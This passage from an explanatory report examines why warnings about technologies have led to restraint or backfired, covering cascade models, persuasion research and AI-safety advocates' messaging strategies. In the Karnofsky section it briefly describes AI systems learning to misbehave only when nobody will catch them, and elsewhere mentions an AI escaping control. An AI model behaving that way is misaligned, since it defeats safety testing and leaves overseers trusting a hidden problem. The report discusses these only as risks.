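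### What the successes had in common

Four conditions could explain why warnings about DNA experiments and CFCs led to restraint. There were few producers to persuade, and they had other work to do or other products to sell. The people who gave the warnings asked for something specific, and nobody risked losing a war by holding back.

| Technology | Few producers? | Alternative available? | Specific remedy? | Military value? | Was there restraint? |
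|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1945 | Yes, one | A demonstration, perhaps | Yes | High | No |
| Nuclear weapons, 1980s | Yes, mainly two | Missile defence, in theory | Yes | High | No freeze, but a treaty in 1987 |
| Assemblers | None yet | Ordinary nanotechnology | No | Possibly high | Nobody has built one |
| Biological weapons, 1990s | No | No | Varied | High | Al-Qaeda pursued them |
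| Cigarettes | Yes, six large American companies | Filters, which did little | Yes, give up smoking | None | After decades |
| DNA experiments | Yes | Safer experiments | Yes | Some | Yes |
| CFCs | Yes | Partly | Yes, by 1987 | Little | Yes |

**Few producers.** Having few producers helps regulation only if some of them can gain from the rule, or at least can't lose much. The FTC, the American consumer regulator, had only six major tobacco manufacturers to deal with when it ordered health warnings in advertisements in 1972, but being few made it easier for them to resist together. Some large producers of CFCs also opposed regulation at first, including Britain, France, Italy, Japan and the Soviet Union (Jehn 2026).

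Cigarette filters were on sale within a few years of the first alarm about smoking, and they helped people keep smoking. An alternative can relieve fear without removing the danger, as Reagan's critics said of his missile defense program, the Strategic Defense Initiative.

It is also unclear whether the alternatives to CFCs came before the treaty or because of it. According to Dialogue Earth, DuPont had identified the leading one in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980. Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, counted patents and scientific articles on 14 possible substitutes and found few from before 1987. After that, patents on the substitutes rose by about 400% and articles by about 500%, relative to those on chemicals with similar uses but no connection with ozone. A second method put the increases at 135% and 180%.

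Dugoua argues that if companies had been hiding a finished product, they would have rushed to patent it as soon as governments signed. Instead, patents rose gradually. Both accounts can be right, since chemists had known of the molecules for decades but did not know how to use them safely in every refrigerator. DuPont only needed to believe that it could develop a substitute.

**A specific remedy.** The nuclear freeze was an unusually specific proposal, and most voters who were asked supported it, but Reagan could still offer a different answer to the same fear. The ozone treaty, by contrast, grew out of an agreement in Vienna that contained no commitment to cut CFCs. Governments first agreed to cooperate and settled the details later. That should make us slower to dismiss a vague declaration, though many lead nowhere.

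Military value alone does not determine whether a technology is restrained. Cigarettes had none, yet companies fought off restraint for decades. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty eliminated missiles that both superpowers had thought worth building. Military value can still limit what voluntary restraint achieves. The scientists who met at Asilomar to discuss the risk of accidents in DNA research kept weapons off their agenda. They did restrain their own work, but this did not bind the Soviet government, which was secretly setting up a biological weapons programme that drew on the new genetics.

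None of the four conditions guarantees restraint, and only one of them, a small number of producers, was present in both successes without qualification. Seven cases can't cover all 16 combinations of four yes-or-no conditions, let alone show which condition matters most. The cases also aren't independent, since Szilárd's generation of physicists taught and inspired many of the scientists who later campaigned against the arms race.

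In most of these cases, companies and governments accepted warnings more readily when the remedy gave them something they wanted, such as a new weapon in 1939, a popular cause in 1983 or a more profitable chemical in 1986. Serving their interests didn't make a remedy good or bad. DuPont's interest happened to coincide with protecting the ozone layer, but the company recognized this only after 12 years and the unexpected discovery of a hole in the layer.

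Advanced AI has few leading developers, just as CFCs had few leading producers. But the American and Chinese governments see great military value in AI, and no company expects to earn more from a slower or narrower kind. In those respects, AI looks more like nuclear weapons in the 1980s. A regulator could try to change that financial incentive, for instance by allowing developers to sell only safer systems, as the ban on CFCs did for their substitutes.

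### The warnings nobody remembers

People who cite history in arguments about AI tend to choose stories with a striking ending. Einstein's letter is famous because someone built the bomb. If the physics had not worked, the letter would be obscure, and nobody would use it to argue that warnings backfire. Successful warnings are also forgotten, because when officials heed a warning early and nothing goes wrong, historians have no disaster to explain, and people may later decide that the danger was imaginary.

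Selective memory can greatly distort the record of earlier warnings. Suppose, with invented figures, that scientists gave 100 warnings about new technologies. Sixty had no effect, 30 led to sensible precautions, and ten had the opposite of the intended effect. If people remember eight of the ten reversals, three of the 30 successes and one of the 60 failures, then two-thirds of the 12 cases they remember are reversals, although reversals made up only a tenth of all the warnings.

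The surviving evidence is also uneven. Lawsuits opened the tobacco companies' files, al-Qaeda's letter came up for sale because of a war, and American law preserves presidents' papers. But most companies that quietly drop a risky product never have to disclose their reasons. Asilomar and Montreal are remembered partly because their organisers and negotiators, who had some interest in presenting them as successes, wrote about them afterwards.

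A historian could study this more fairly by choosing the warnings before looking at what happened to them. For example, they could take every letter about the danger of a new technology published in a journal such as *Science* between 1950 and 1990, and follow each one for 20 years. Most would probably be dull, but including them would show how often warnings are forgotten, which a collection of famous cases cannot show.

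## How far these reactions can be predicted

Even a complete record of past warnings would give only average odds, such as how often a warning led to precautions. But someone about to publish an open letter wants to know what will happen to that letter, which is hard to predict partly because people respond to each other as well as to the letter. Sociologists and economists have built simple mathematical models of this process, and other researchers have tested how well anyone can predict what will persuade people.

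### When people wait for others to act

A senator might back a halt to AI development only after 20 colleagues have done so, and an engineer might criticise an AI company only after two others have. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, called this number a person's threshold. At that number, the person begins to gain more from acting than they lose. His main example was a riot, which is safer to join when it is large because the police are less likely to catch any one rioter.

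Suppose 100 people are in a square, and each has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. One person has a threshold of 0, another has 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 joins in, which is enough for the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the first person still breaks a window, but everyone else is waiting for at least two people to act, so nobody joins. Newspapers would describe a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker in the second, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

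The same reasoning works for any crowd. Let *F*(*x*) be the share of people whose threshold is *x* or lower, and let *r* be the share who have already acted. At the next step everyone with a threshold of *r* or lower acts, so the new share is *F*(*r*). The process stops when this adds nobody:

*r* = *F*(*r*)

In the altered crowd, 1% have acted and only 1% have a threshold of 1% or lower, so no one else joins. In the original crowd, 2% have a threshold that low, so a second person acts, and each new rioter is enough to trigger the next until everyone has joined.

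Sudden jumps also occur when thresholds are less regular. Granovetter tried a bell curve of thresholds with an average of 25. If most people's thresholds are close to the average, at most about six people riot. Once the standard deviation, a measure of spread, passes about 12.2, nearly all 100 do. The formula gives about four rioters at a standard deviation of 12 and almost 100 at 13.

Chance can produce the same contrast. Suppose a city has equal numbers of people at every threshold from 0 to 99, and crowds of 100 gather at random. Granovetter calculated that 37% of the crowds would contain nobody willing to start, and another 14% would contain one such person but nobody ready to go second. Just over half the crowds would therefore produce one rioter or none, while another crowd from the same city might produce dozens. Friendships can also change the outcome. In simulations where people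 gave more weight to their friends than to strangers, the crowd that had produced 100 rioters most often produced only one.

Macy and Evtushenko credit Granovetter with shifting attention from people's average interest in acting to how that interest varies from person to person. Opinion polls mostly report averages, so a poll can show that most Americans want superintelligence delayed without showing whether any senator would be willing to support a delay after just one other senator had.

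The model covers only yes-or-no decisions, and in its simplest form everyone can see what everyone else is doing. It takes thresholds as given, though a persuasive warning might lower them. Thresholds would also be hard to measure, since few people could say exactly how many colleagues would have to speak out before they would do so themselves.

### When people copy what others seem to believe

People may also follow others because they think the others know something. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed how this can lead a crowd of sensible people to the wrong answer.

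Their model can be applied to a warning that is equally likely to be right or wrong. People decide one after another whether to endorse it. Each has some private evidence, which points to the truth with probability *p*, and can see what earlier people decided but not why. Anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced tosses a coin.

Suppose the warning is right. The first person follows their own evidence and so endorses it with probability *p*. If the second person's evidence is also favourable, they endorse it too. If their evidence is unfavourable, it cancels out the first person's and they toss a coin. The chance that both endorse the warning is therefore

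*p*² + *p*(1 − *p*)/2 = *p*(1 + *p*)/2

The third person should then endorse the warning whatever their own evidence. Unfavourable evidence would cancel out the first endorsement, but the second would still count slightly in the warning's favour. Since the third person would have endorsed it either way, the fourth person learns nothing new from that decision and does the same. This is an informational cascade, and in the basic model it never ends.

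By the same reasoning, the first two people both reject the warning, and everyone follows them, with probability (1 − *p*)(2 − *p*)/2. If the first two disagree, which has probability *p*(1 − *p*), their decisions cancel out and the third person is in the same position as the first. To find the chance that the crowd eventually settles on the right answer, divide the chance of a correct cascade after two people by the chance of any cascade:

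*p*(1 + *p*) / 2(1 − *p* + *p*²)

If each person's evidence is right 60% of the time, the first two people start a correct cascade 48% of the time and a wrong one 28% of the time. In the other 24%, the process starts again. In the long run the crowd is right about 63% of the time, only slightly better than one person alone. If 101 people instead shared their evidence and went with the majority, they would be right about 98% of the time.

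A million endorsements might therefore rest on the evidence of only two people. The same applies when a million people dismiss a warning because everyone around them does.

The result depends on people seeing other people's decisions without the reasons for them. Readers of an open letter can examine its arguments, which should help them decide better, but a repost on social media may show only that someone agreed. The model also assumes that people decide in a fixed order, have independent evidence of equal quality and gain nothing from fitting in.

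Early endorsements matter because if the best-informed person decides first, everyone else follows, even if that person's evidence is only slightly better than theirs. Bikhchandani and colleagues found that later people would do better if the first person were slightly less well informed than the others, because the second person would then use their own evidence too. Senior colleagues of Jacob Coxon backed his thread soon after he posted it, so readers who couldn't judge the risk themselves had good reason to follow.

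Because a cascade rests on so little evidence, a small amount of new public information can end it. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe 84 maize growers in a New Mexico village who learned of a hybrid seed that yielded three times as much as their old one. None used it in 1945, 60% did by 1947, and only 3% did in 1949. The villagers had decided that the hybrid tasted worse. Public support for a warning could disappear just as quickly.

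More information usually helps the crowd. If each person's evidence is right 75% of the time, the crowd settles on the right answer 81% of the time. With an average of ten public announcements for every 1,000 people, each as reliable as one person's evidence, that rises to 98%. But weak evidence announced before anyone has decided can do harm, because people may then rely on it and reveal less of what they know. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that early reports about oat bran and cholesterol set off a fad in this way.

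### When interested parties feed the process

Unlike those models, *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) includes people who try to steer the crowd. It starts from the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. The more people talk about a danger, the more likely it seems, which leads them to talk about it more.

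Some people join in because they think the people around them are better informed. Others want approval, or fear looking callous or foolish, and say things they don't fully believe. Kuran and Sunstein imagine a resident of Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built around a chemical dump, who at first thinks the newspapers are overreacting. She finds fewer and fewer neighbours who agree, begins to wonder what she has missed, and eventually joins in. Once she stops voicing her doubts, the remaining sceptics find it harder to speak.

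Kuran and Sunstein call the people who try to start such cascades "availability entrepreneurs". These people choose striking incidents, compare them with past disasters and pass selected information to journalists. Kuran and Sunstein think that many of them, perhaps most, more or less believe what they say, partly because everyone they know believes it. They also think such campaigns can do good by drawing attention to a serious problem that people had ignored or were afraid to mention.

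The people who would pay for the remedy then campaign too. After the oil tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in 1989, environmental groups used the disaster to demand stricter rules, while oil and shipping companies accused them of raising false alarms and advertised their own greener practices. The reactions to Coxon's thread followed much the same pattern, with alarm spreading in some groups and talk of a "psyop" in others. Two opposite cascades can run at the same time because a cascade can stay within one group.

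The theory also persuaded Andreessen, an opponent of AI regulation. In *Availability Cascades*, he calls it the most important idea he has come across in 20 years and introduces it with a quotation about politicians who frighten the public with imaginary hobgoblins. But a belief that spread through a cascade may still be true, and Kuran and Sunstein note that cascades can also lead people to ignore very serious dangers.

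Their account explains scares better than it predicts them. In a footnote they concede that small events "can make a huge difference" and that nobody can always identify them, even afterwards. They also mention that constant news coverage of AIDS did not have the effect one might expect. In the late 1980s, after years of reports, a significant share of gay American men were still having unprotected sex.

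### Eight versions of the same market

If chance plays such a large part, the same events would turn out differently a second time. Real events can't be rerun, so Salganik, Dodds and Watts created several copies of the same music market in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), often called the Music Lab study. In two experiments, 14,341 people, mostly from a website for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked.

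Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The rest also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers divided this second group at random into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts, which started at zero. In the first experiment, the songs appeared in random order. In the second, the most downloaded songs came first, which made their popularity more noticeable.

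In every world where people could see download counts, downloads were spread more unequally across songs than in the group that chose independently. A song's share of downloads also varied more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. Both effects were stronger in the second experiment. Since the worlds had the same songs and similar people, studying the songs or the people could not have shown which song would win in a particular world.

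Quality still had some effect on a song's success. The songs that people liked best when choosing alone rarely did badly, and the least liked rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Salganik and colleagues add that when people can see one another's choices, they seem to agree more, so a hit looks predictable afterwards. This may be one reason people have offered competing explanations for why Coxon's thread spread so much further than similar resignations.

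People may think harder about whether AI could kill everyone than about which song to choose. But the participants could not talk to each other and saw no advertising or news coverage. Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be much stronger in real markets.

In a second study, *Leading the Herd Astray*, researchers reversed the download counts so that unpopular songs looked popular. Most of these songs then became popular. The effect did not hold across the whole market, partly because the very best songs recovered. This is some reason to think that paid posts can make a warning, or an attack on one, genuinely popular, though perhaps not if the argument is very bad.

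### Can professionals tell which messages will persuade?

Forecasters might do better at predicting how a message will affect the people who read it than at predicting what a whole country will do.

Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) compared such predictions with measured effects in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*. They asked 1,524 political practitioners and 21,247 members of the public how well 172 messages on 21 political issues would work, and both groups did barely better than chance. The practitioners worked for campaigns, polling firms and advocacy organisations, according to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024).

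One likely reason is that most messages on an issue have fairly similar effects, which makes it hard to pick the best. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) draws on every test that 51 left-leaning American campaigns ran through one company in 2018 and 2020, so the campaigns could not hide their failures. The tests comprised 146 experiments on 617 advertisements, with more than 500,000 participants.

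| Elections | Average effect of an ad on vote choice | Standard deviation between ads |
|---|---|---|
| 2018, below the presidency | 2.3 points | 1.5 points |
| 2020, below the presidency | 1.2 points | 0.5 points |
| 2020, president | 0.8 points | 0.3 points |

In 2018, an ad one standard deviation better than average moved 3.8% of people, compared with 2.3% for an average ad. That difference could decide a close election if the ad reached millions, though Hewitt and colleagues expect much smaller effects outside an experiment.

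They also checked whether popular theories could identify the better ads in advance. Consultants and academics have argued for negative ads, new facts, testimonials from ordinary people, and appeals to anger or enthusiasm. None of these features did much to predict which ads worked better, and features that seemed to help in 2018 did not help in similar races in 2020. Someone who finds one year that stories about children work better than statistics should therefore test this again before relying on it.

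Even testing a message may not predict how people will react to it a few weeks later. *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors* describes a message about Covid-19 that beat a standard public health message in one study but showed no clear advantage when researchers repeated the study about two weeks later under nearly identical conditions. The researchers suggest that the first result was luck or that Americans had made up their minds about the pandemic in the meantime.

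In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, 1,034 academics, practitioners and members of the public predicted how seven messages about masks would affect Republicans and Democrats. Their predictions were related to the results, and the academics and practitioners were more accurate than the public, but every group expected larger effects than the messages had. Advocates may also overestimate the effect of their own warnings, especially after months of work on the wording.

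### Language models as forecasters

In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues asked GPT-4 to answer the questions from 70 American survey experiments as a representative sample of Americans would. Its predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, and it did at least as well as human forecasters.

Bickley, a researcher at Queensland University of Technology, points out that GPT-4 was good at ranking messages but predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. Its forecasts could still correlate closely with the results, because doubling every effect leaves a correlation unchanged. Averaging its forecasts with people's gave better results than using either alone. GPT-4 may have succeeded where Broockman and colleagues' practitioners did so badly partly because its task was easier. The 70 experiments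 covered more varied subjects, and the differences between their effects may have been easier to spot.

GPT-4 dates from 2023, and forecasts have improved since. In 2025 researchers trained a smaller model on the answers of about 400,000 participants in 210 experiments. Its predictions for studies outside its training data were 26% closer to the distribution of people's actual answers than before the training.

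Predicting what a particular person thinks is harder. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reports on a study in which "digital twins", AI agents modelled on real individuals, did not yet reproduce those individuals' views. This matters because a warning's effect may depend on how one president or investor reacts. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (Van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) concludes that simulated answers are sometimes close to real ones but are unreliable, and recommends using them to make studies of real people more precise.

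Bickley thinks simulated answers may be especially poor on new issues and during fast-moving events. Opinion about AI in September 2026 was new and changing quickly. A model trained before the Hugging Face attack would have had no training data on how news of the attack changed people's reactions to the next warning.

Opponents can use the same tools. The study also tested whether GPT-4 could pick out social media posts likely to make people less willing to have a Covid vaccine. If a model can do that, a lobbyist could use it to choose the most damaging of 50 replies to an open letter.

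### How a small audience can reverse the total

Even a perfect forecast of the average reader's reaction could be wrong about a warning's overall effect, because some readers have far more power than others. Estimating the overall effect means multiplying the number of people in each audience by the chance that one of them interprets the warning a certain way and by the effect that person would have, then adding up the results for every audience and interpretation.

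All the figures in this table are invented. One unit is the effect of one voter who starts to support caution.

| Audience | Number reached | Accepts the remedy | Unmoved | Acts against it | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 1,000,000 | 20%, +1 each | 70% | 10%, −1 each | +100,000 |
| Legislators and their staff | 1,000 | 30%, +200 each | 60% | 10%, −200 each | +40,000 |
| Investors and founders | 100 | 50%, +2,000 each | 30% | 20%, −20,000 each | −300,000 |
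| All | 1,001,100 | | | | −160,000 |

In every audience, more people accept the remedy than act against it. But the warning still does harm overall, because 20 investors and founders conclude that they should build the technology first.

The total also depends heavily on guesses about that small group. If 12 of them acted against the warning instead of 20, and the other eight were unmoved, the total would be zero. With 10 it would be +40,000, and with 14 it would be −40,000. The total would also be positive if all 20 acted against the warning but each did half as much harm. Nobody knows such figures with anywhere near this accuracy.

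Knowing the exact probabilities wouldn't remove the uncertainty either. If each of the 100 investors had a 12% chance of acting against the warning and they decided independently, usually between about 9 and 15 would do so, and the total would range from +60,000 to −60,000. Investors also watch one another, as Granovetter's rioters did, which would make very high and very low numbers more likely.

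The example's figures are invented, so it doesn't show that real warnings do more harm than good. With other figures, a warning that the public ignored could still do more good than harm if it reached a few powerful readers. If one of the 100 was a president who signed a treaty, that could outweigh everything else in the table.

### What can be forecast

Advocates can forecast a message's average effect on ordinary readers reasonably well if they test it on a random sample shortly before using it. Without a test, the best guess is that the effect will be small and that an alternative version would do about as well.

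Many of the replies are also predictable. People who stand to lose from a remedy have an obvious reason to oppose it, and they tend to reuse arguments they already have, as Coxon's critics did. To test such forecasts, researchers could write down the replies they expect before a warning is published, then count how many of them people make.

The amount of damage the replies will do is harder to predict. *Communicating the effectiveness and ineffectiveness of government policies*, a review of earlier experiments, found that evidence that a policy fails lowers support for it about as much as evidence that it works raises support. Advocates of a halt should therefore take seriously the reply that other countries would carry on. But the review concluded that existing studies could not show what happens when people hear many competing messages, as they do in real debates.

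The timing and size of these reactions are much harder to predict. When Coxon posted his thread, a forecaster could have judged it more likely than most posts to spread widely, but could not have known that it would spread so much further than news of similar resignations.

The hardest thing to predict may be who will take up an argument and for what purpose. Few people would have foreseen that Hassabis's remark to Musk would help bring DeepMind an investor, or that Amodei's call for a slowdown would lead to a lawsuit. A forecaster could list such possibilities in advance, but the list would be long and most of them would never happen.

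Forecasts can still be useful if they are given as probabilities. A forecaster might say that a letter has a 5% chance of dominating the news for a week and a 2% chance of leading someone to found a rival company. One letter isn't enough to check those figures, but if 100 letters are given the same 5% chance, about five should dominate the news. If 30 do, the forecaster was wrong.

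## How advocates try to keep their arguments from being misused

Nobody can reliably predict who will take up a warning, so advocates try to give warnings that are hard to misuse. They disagree about how. Some want to explain more, some want to be blunter, and others would rather talk about more immediate dangers or withhold some information.

### Say the whole argument

Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy and joined Anthropic in 2025. *Spreading messages to help with the most important century*, a January 2023 post on his blog Cold Takes, describes how a conversation about AI can go wrong. An advocate wants to convince a friend that AI could be very powerful and that building it carelessly would be dangerous. The advocate starts with AI's power, because otherwise the friend won't care about the danger. But the power is also easier to understand, so the friend accepts only that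 part and rushes to help the right people build AI first.

Karnofsky would rather people did not say only that AI will be powerful. He has a similar worry about saying only that AI is dangerous, because "dangerous" suggests "powerful". People who don't know why AI is dangerous may also relax too soon. Companies could train away the bad behaviour they can see, while their systems learn to misbehave only when nobody will catch them. Incidents would then become rarer, and the public would think the problem was solved.

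He wants advocates to add that AI could harm the people who build it, that safety tests can be misleading, and that developers should demonstrate safety before releasing a powerful system. The first point is a direct reply to the friend. He also prefers repeated conversations to viral posts because he wants people to understand the argument well enough to defend it.

However, a complete argument is hard to pass on intact, and the remedy could disappear in retelling, as most of the information did in the triclosan experiment. Karnofsky's evidence is also hard to check. He says he has seen the build-it-first reaction in several significant cases but shouldn't give examples.

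### Say it bluntly

Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published its communications strategy in May 2024. MIRI wants the major powers to shut down development of the most advanced AI worldwide. It expects ordinary politics to turn strong proposals into useless compromises, and thinks legislators will pass strict enough laws only if they understand that superintelligence could kill their own children.

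Advisers told MIRI to be more diplomatic. It gave three reasons for refusing: many other groups already take that approach, audiences notice manipulation, and mild language cannot justify such a drastic remedy. It added that many people at those groups agree with it in private but give a "watered-down version" in public. MIRI accepts that some people will ignore it or stop inviting it to meetings. As a smaller request, it also asks governments and companies to prepare an "off-switch" so they could halt development later.

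The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is hard to turn into an argument for racing to build advanced AI, because "anyone" includes the reader's own country. It is also short enough for people to repeat accurately. But the title guards against the argument for racing only if readers believe that death is nearly certain. If they think the risk is smaller, they can still argue that a rival would carry on anyway.

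Survey participants found messages about extinction less compelling than messages about jobs, but legislators may react differently. A three-person team at the campaign group ControlAI used the extinction argument to persuade more than 100 British parliamentarians from several parties to publicly support AI safety measures. But a public statement commits a politician to less than a vote does, and the team could answer questions, while survey participants saw only a short message.

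### Lead with nearer harms

A British trial in March 2026 gives campaigners another reason to talk about nearer harms. The Social Change Lab, a research group, had 3,467 adults read about different harms from AI and measured their willingness to act. Environmental harm was the most effective subject. On an index that set its score at 100, job loss scored 58 and extinction 14. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

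Supporters of this approach hope that action on a familiar harm will lead to broader rules. They cite the case of Molly Russell, a British teenager who died in 2017 after seeing material about suicide and self-harm online. Her father's campaign helped bring about the Online Safety Act, which covers much more than that material. But the act still deals with online services, the source of the original harm, while a law on data centres' water use would have to expand much further to cover superintelligence.

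A campaigner who worries about both children's chatbots and extinction can openly work on both. But it is dishonest to oppose a data centre over its water use while hiding from the neighbours that the main aim is to slow superintelligence. If a reporter finds out, opponents will have good evidence for their claim that AI safety is a manipulation campaign.

Arnold and Toner suggest policies that people can openly support for different reasons. Public reporting of AI incidents, for example, would expose discrimination today and might reveal early signs of a system escaping control. They also propose outside audits, disclosure rules and clear liability for harm. These policies are better suited to campaigners who want regulation than to those who want a ban.

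### Work quietly with companies and officials

In 2022, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander imagined oil companies and environmental activists belonging to one friendly "fossil fuel community" and going to the same parties. He thought AI companies and AI safety researchers had much the same relationship. The comparison illustrates the charge that friendly critics lend companies credibility, but Alexander still thought the case for turning against the companies was weak.

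The companies paid for safety teams and gave them access to new models, and a hostile campaign might have ended both. It would also have hurt the companies most sensitive to public criticism. Alexander asked, using invented dates, whether it would be better for OpenAI to build superintelligence in 2040 or for Facebook, which he thought cared less about safety, to build it in 2044.

The drawbacks of private influence are easier to see than the benefits, because outsiders rarely learn what a company would have done without it. Open Philanthropy's grant and board seat associated OpenAI with people who worried about safety, but did not give them lasting control. Quiet work with governments can also look like a plot once reporters trace who knew whom, as they did with the officials behind the American chip controls. Working privately also gives the public little to judge. Alexander wrote that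 when he asked AI policy specialists for their plan, some told him that someone else was working on it or that it might be secret.

### Withhold some claims

Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) examines how true information can cause harm or help someone cause it. Some information is dangerous because it is new, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. But drawing attention to something already known can also be dangerous, as the al-Qaeda memo shows.

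Keeping such information private is difficult when many people have it. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called one reason the "unilateralist's curse". Suppose ten people know something that would do more harm than good if it came out. Each has a 5% chance of wrongly thinking it safe to publish, and they decide independently. The chance that at least one of them publishes is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

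If 50 people could each publish a risky argument, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that at least one publishes it is about 92%. The person who most underestimates the risk decides for everyone, even if all of them mean well. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position consult one another and give weight to what the group would choose.

That rule can also silence someone who is right. If a company's employees all gain from its success, an employee who defers to the others may never warn the public. Secrecy prevents outsiders from correcting mistakes, and it looks bad if the secret gets out.

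Karnofsky tried a milder form of restraint. He wrote about the "most important century" partly because he thought a period as long as a century would excite would-be builders less, and he accepted podcast invitations but did not seek them. This approach made more sense before ChatGPT. Companies now advertise what AI can do, so an advocate who avoids the subject conceals very little, although instructions for making a weapon are still worth withholding.

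### Safeguards for a public warning

Advocates can propose policies that are measurable, such as a limit on computing power that inspectors can check, because these are harder to pretend to support. A company can say it supports "responsible development" without changing anything. But opponents can object to the threshold itself, as Newsom did with California's bill.

**Advocates use messengers from several parties.** The signatories of the October 2025 superintelligence statement included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, and Susan Rice, who worked for Obama and Biden. A year later, Trump still accused Democrats of stoking a panic. But Republicans who already trust someone calling for caution have a reason not to follow him automatically. Advocates could test this by randomly varying which politician a message quotes and measuring the effect on each party's supporters.

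**Disclosure of funding.** If a campaign names its donors, opponents can't claim to have exposed them, though they can still attack the donors. But disclosure does not make advice reliable. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers. Some advisers earned more if the estimates were high. Those who had to disclose this exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough.

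### Answer the reply in advance

A fourth safeguard is inoculation, also called prebunking. The American psychologist William McGuire developed the idea in the early 1960s by analogy with vaccination. People are told that someone will try to change their minds, then read a weak version of the argument and a reply to it. This is meant to help them resist the full argument later. An advocate of caution about AI might write: "You will hear that slowing down means losing to China. That assumes no agreement is possible, but each country could inspect the other's data centres."

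A 2010 meta-analysis of 54 tests found that inoculated people resisted later arguments better than people who received no message, by about 0.43 standard deviations. Resistance persisted over moderate delays but declined after two weeks. More recent research has mostly been about misinformation. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* covers 42 studies, but 35 of them measured the effect immediately and so provide little evidence of how long it lasts.

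*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) measured the decline. In one experiment, 1,825 people saw a misleading petition suggesting that scientists disagree about whether humans cause global warming. Among people tested immediately, the petition alone lowered the average estimate of scientific agreement from 84% to 80%, but the average rose from 85% to 92% for those who read an inoculation message first.

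The effect was 0.74 standard deviations at first, 0.38 after eight days and 0.28 after 29 days. For people who reread the message after about a week, it was 0.48 at 29 days, but the difference from a single reading was not statistically significant. How much people remembered predicted the lasting effect better than how motivated they were to resist.

Some effects may last longer. *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* (Van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues, 2026) reports one that lasted five months in a field study on Instagram.

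Reasonable people can predict that China would carry on, so research on policy arguments is more relevant here than research on misinformation. Niederdeppe, Gollust and Barry (2014) tested inoculation in the American debate over taxes on sugary drinks. People who read a reply to the industry's arguments supported the tax more at first, but strong opposing arguments later cancelled the gain. "Like the flu shot, it's not forever," Niederdeppe said in *Like the flu shot, message inoculation won't last forever* (Medical Xpress, 2014).

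Australian researchers had somewhat better results with a public health policy. They contacted 3,285 people again about two weeks after the first message and showed them an industry argument. People who had seen the case for the policy combined with either an inoculation or a personal story resisted the industry's argument most consistently. Only the version with the story had raised support at first.

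Advocates who use inoculation on the race argument would therefore have to repeat the inoculation, perhaps every few weeks. They should also present the race argument fairly, because someone who has heard only a weak version may feel deceived when an opponent makes the strong one.

### One message, rewritten

Here is an invented warning of 27 words:

> AI will soon outperform every human expert, from scientists to generals. Nobody knows how to control it. Our government must act now.

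| Premise | Wording | How someone could misuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | "from scientists to generals" | A defence ministry asks for money to build it |
| Timing | "soon" | An investor puts money into the leading companies |
| Danger | "Nobody knows how to control it" | A company says that only careful builders like itself should have it |
| Remedy | "must act now" | A government speeds up its own programme |

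The last line is the weakest, because almost any policy counts as acting. A rewritten version could say:

> Companies are trying to build AI that would outperform every human expert. Some researchers expect it within ten years and others much later. Nobody knows how to control it, so it would endanger the country that built it as well as its rivals. No country should build it, including ours. Our government should seek a treaty with China that limits the computing power anyone may use to train a model and lets each side inspect the other's data centres. Until the treaty is in place, our government should require outside safety tests of every company near that limit, including those that support this proposal.

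A minister can no longer quote the whole message in support of a national programme, and a company can't use it to seek an exemption. But the new message is more than three times as long as the earlier version and less dramatic. It will lose the support of people who want government action but distrust any treaty with China. The campaign would also have to publish a figure for the limit on computing power and lower it over time, because better methods let developers train equally capable models with less.

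If people remember only one sentence, "No country should build it, including ours" would be a good one. It still won't persuade an official who doesn't believe in the danger because they think American engineers could control the technology.

Since professionals are poor at guessing which messages persuade, a campaign should test both versions. It could show each version to a different random group, follow it with the argument about China, and ask two weeks later whether the government should build AI faster or slow down. The version that leaves fewer people wanting to build faster is safer, even if the other is more moving. A survey would still miss the few founders and officials whose reactions could matter most.

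### The July 2026 plan

Kokotajlo and five co-authors added a far more detailed remedy to their warning. In 2025 his forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a race to superintelligence ends in extinction or rule by a tiny group. Vice President Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look*. *AI 2027* was a forecast, so readers had to choose their own remedy. On 9 July 2026 the project published a recommendation, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to delay superintelligence until 2040.

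Alexander, who wrote some of the text but is not listed as an author, explains the mechanics in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026):

1. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few factories can make.
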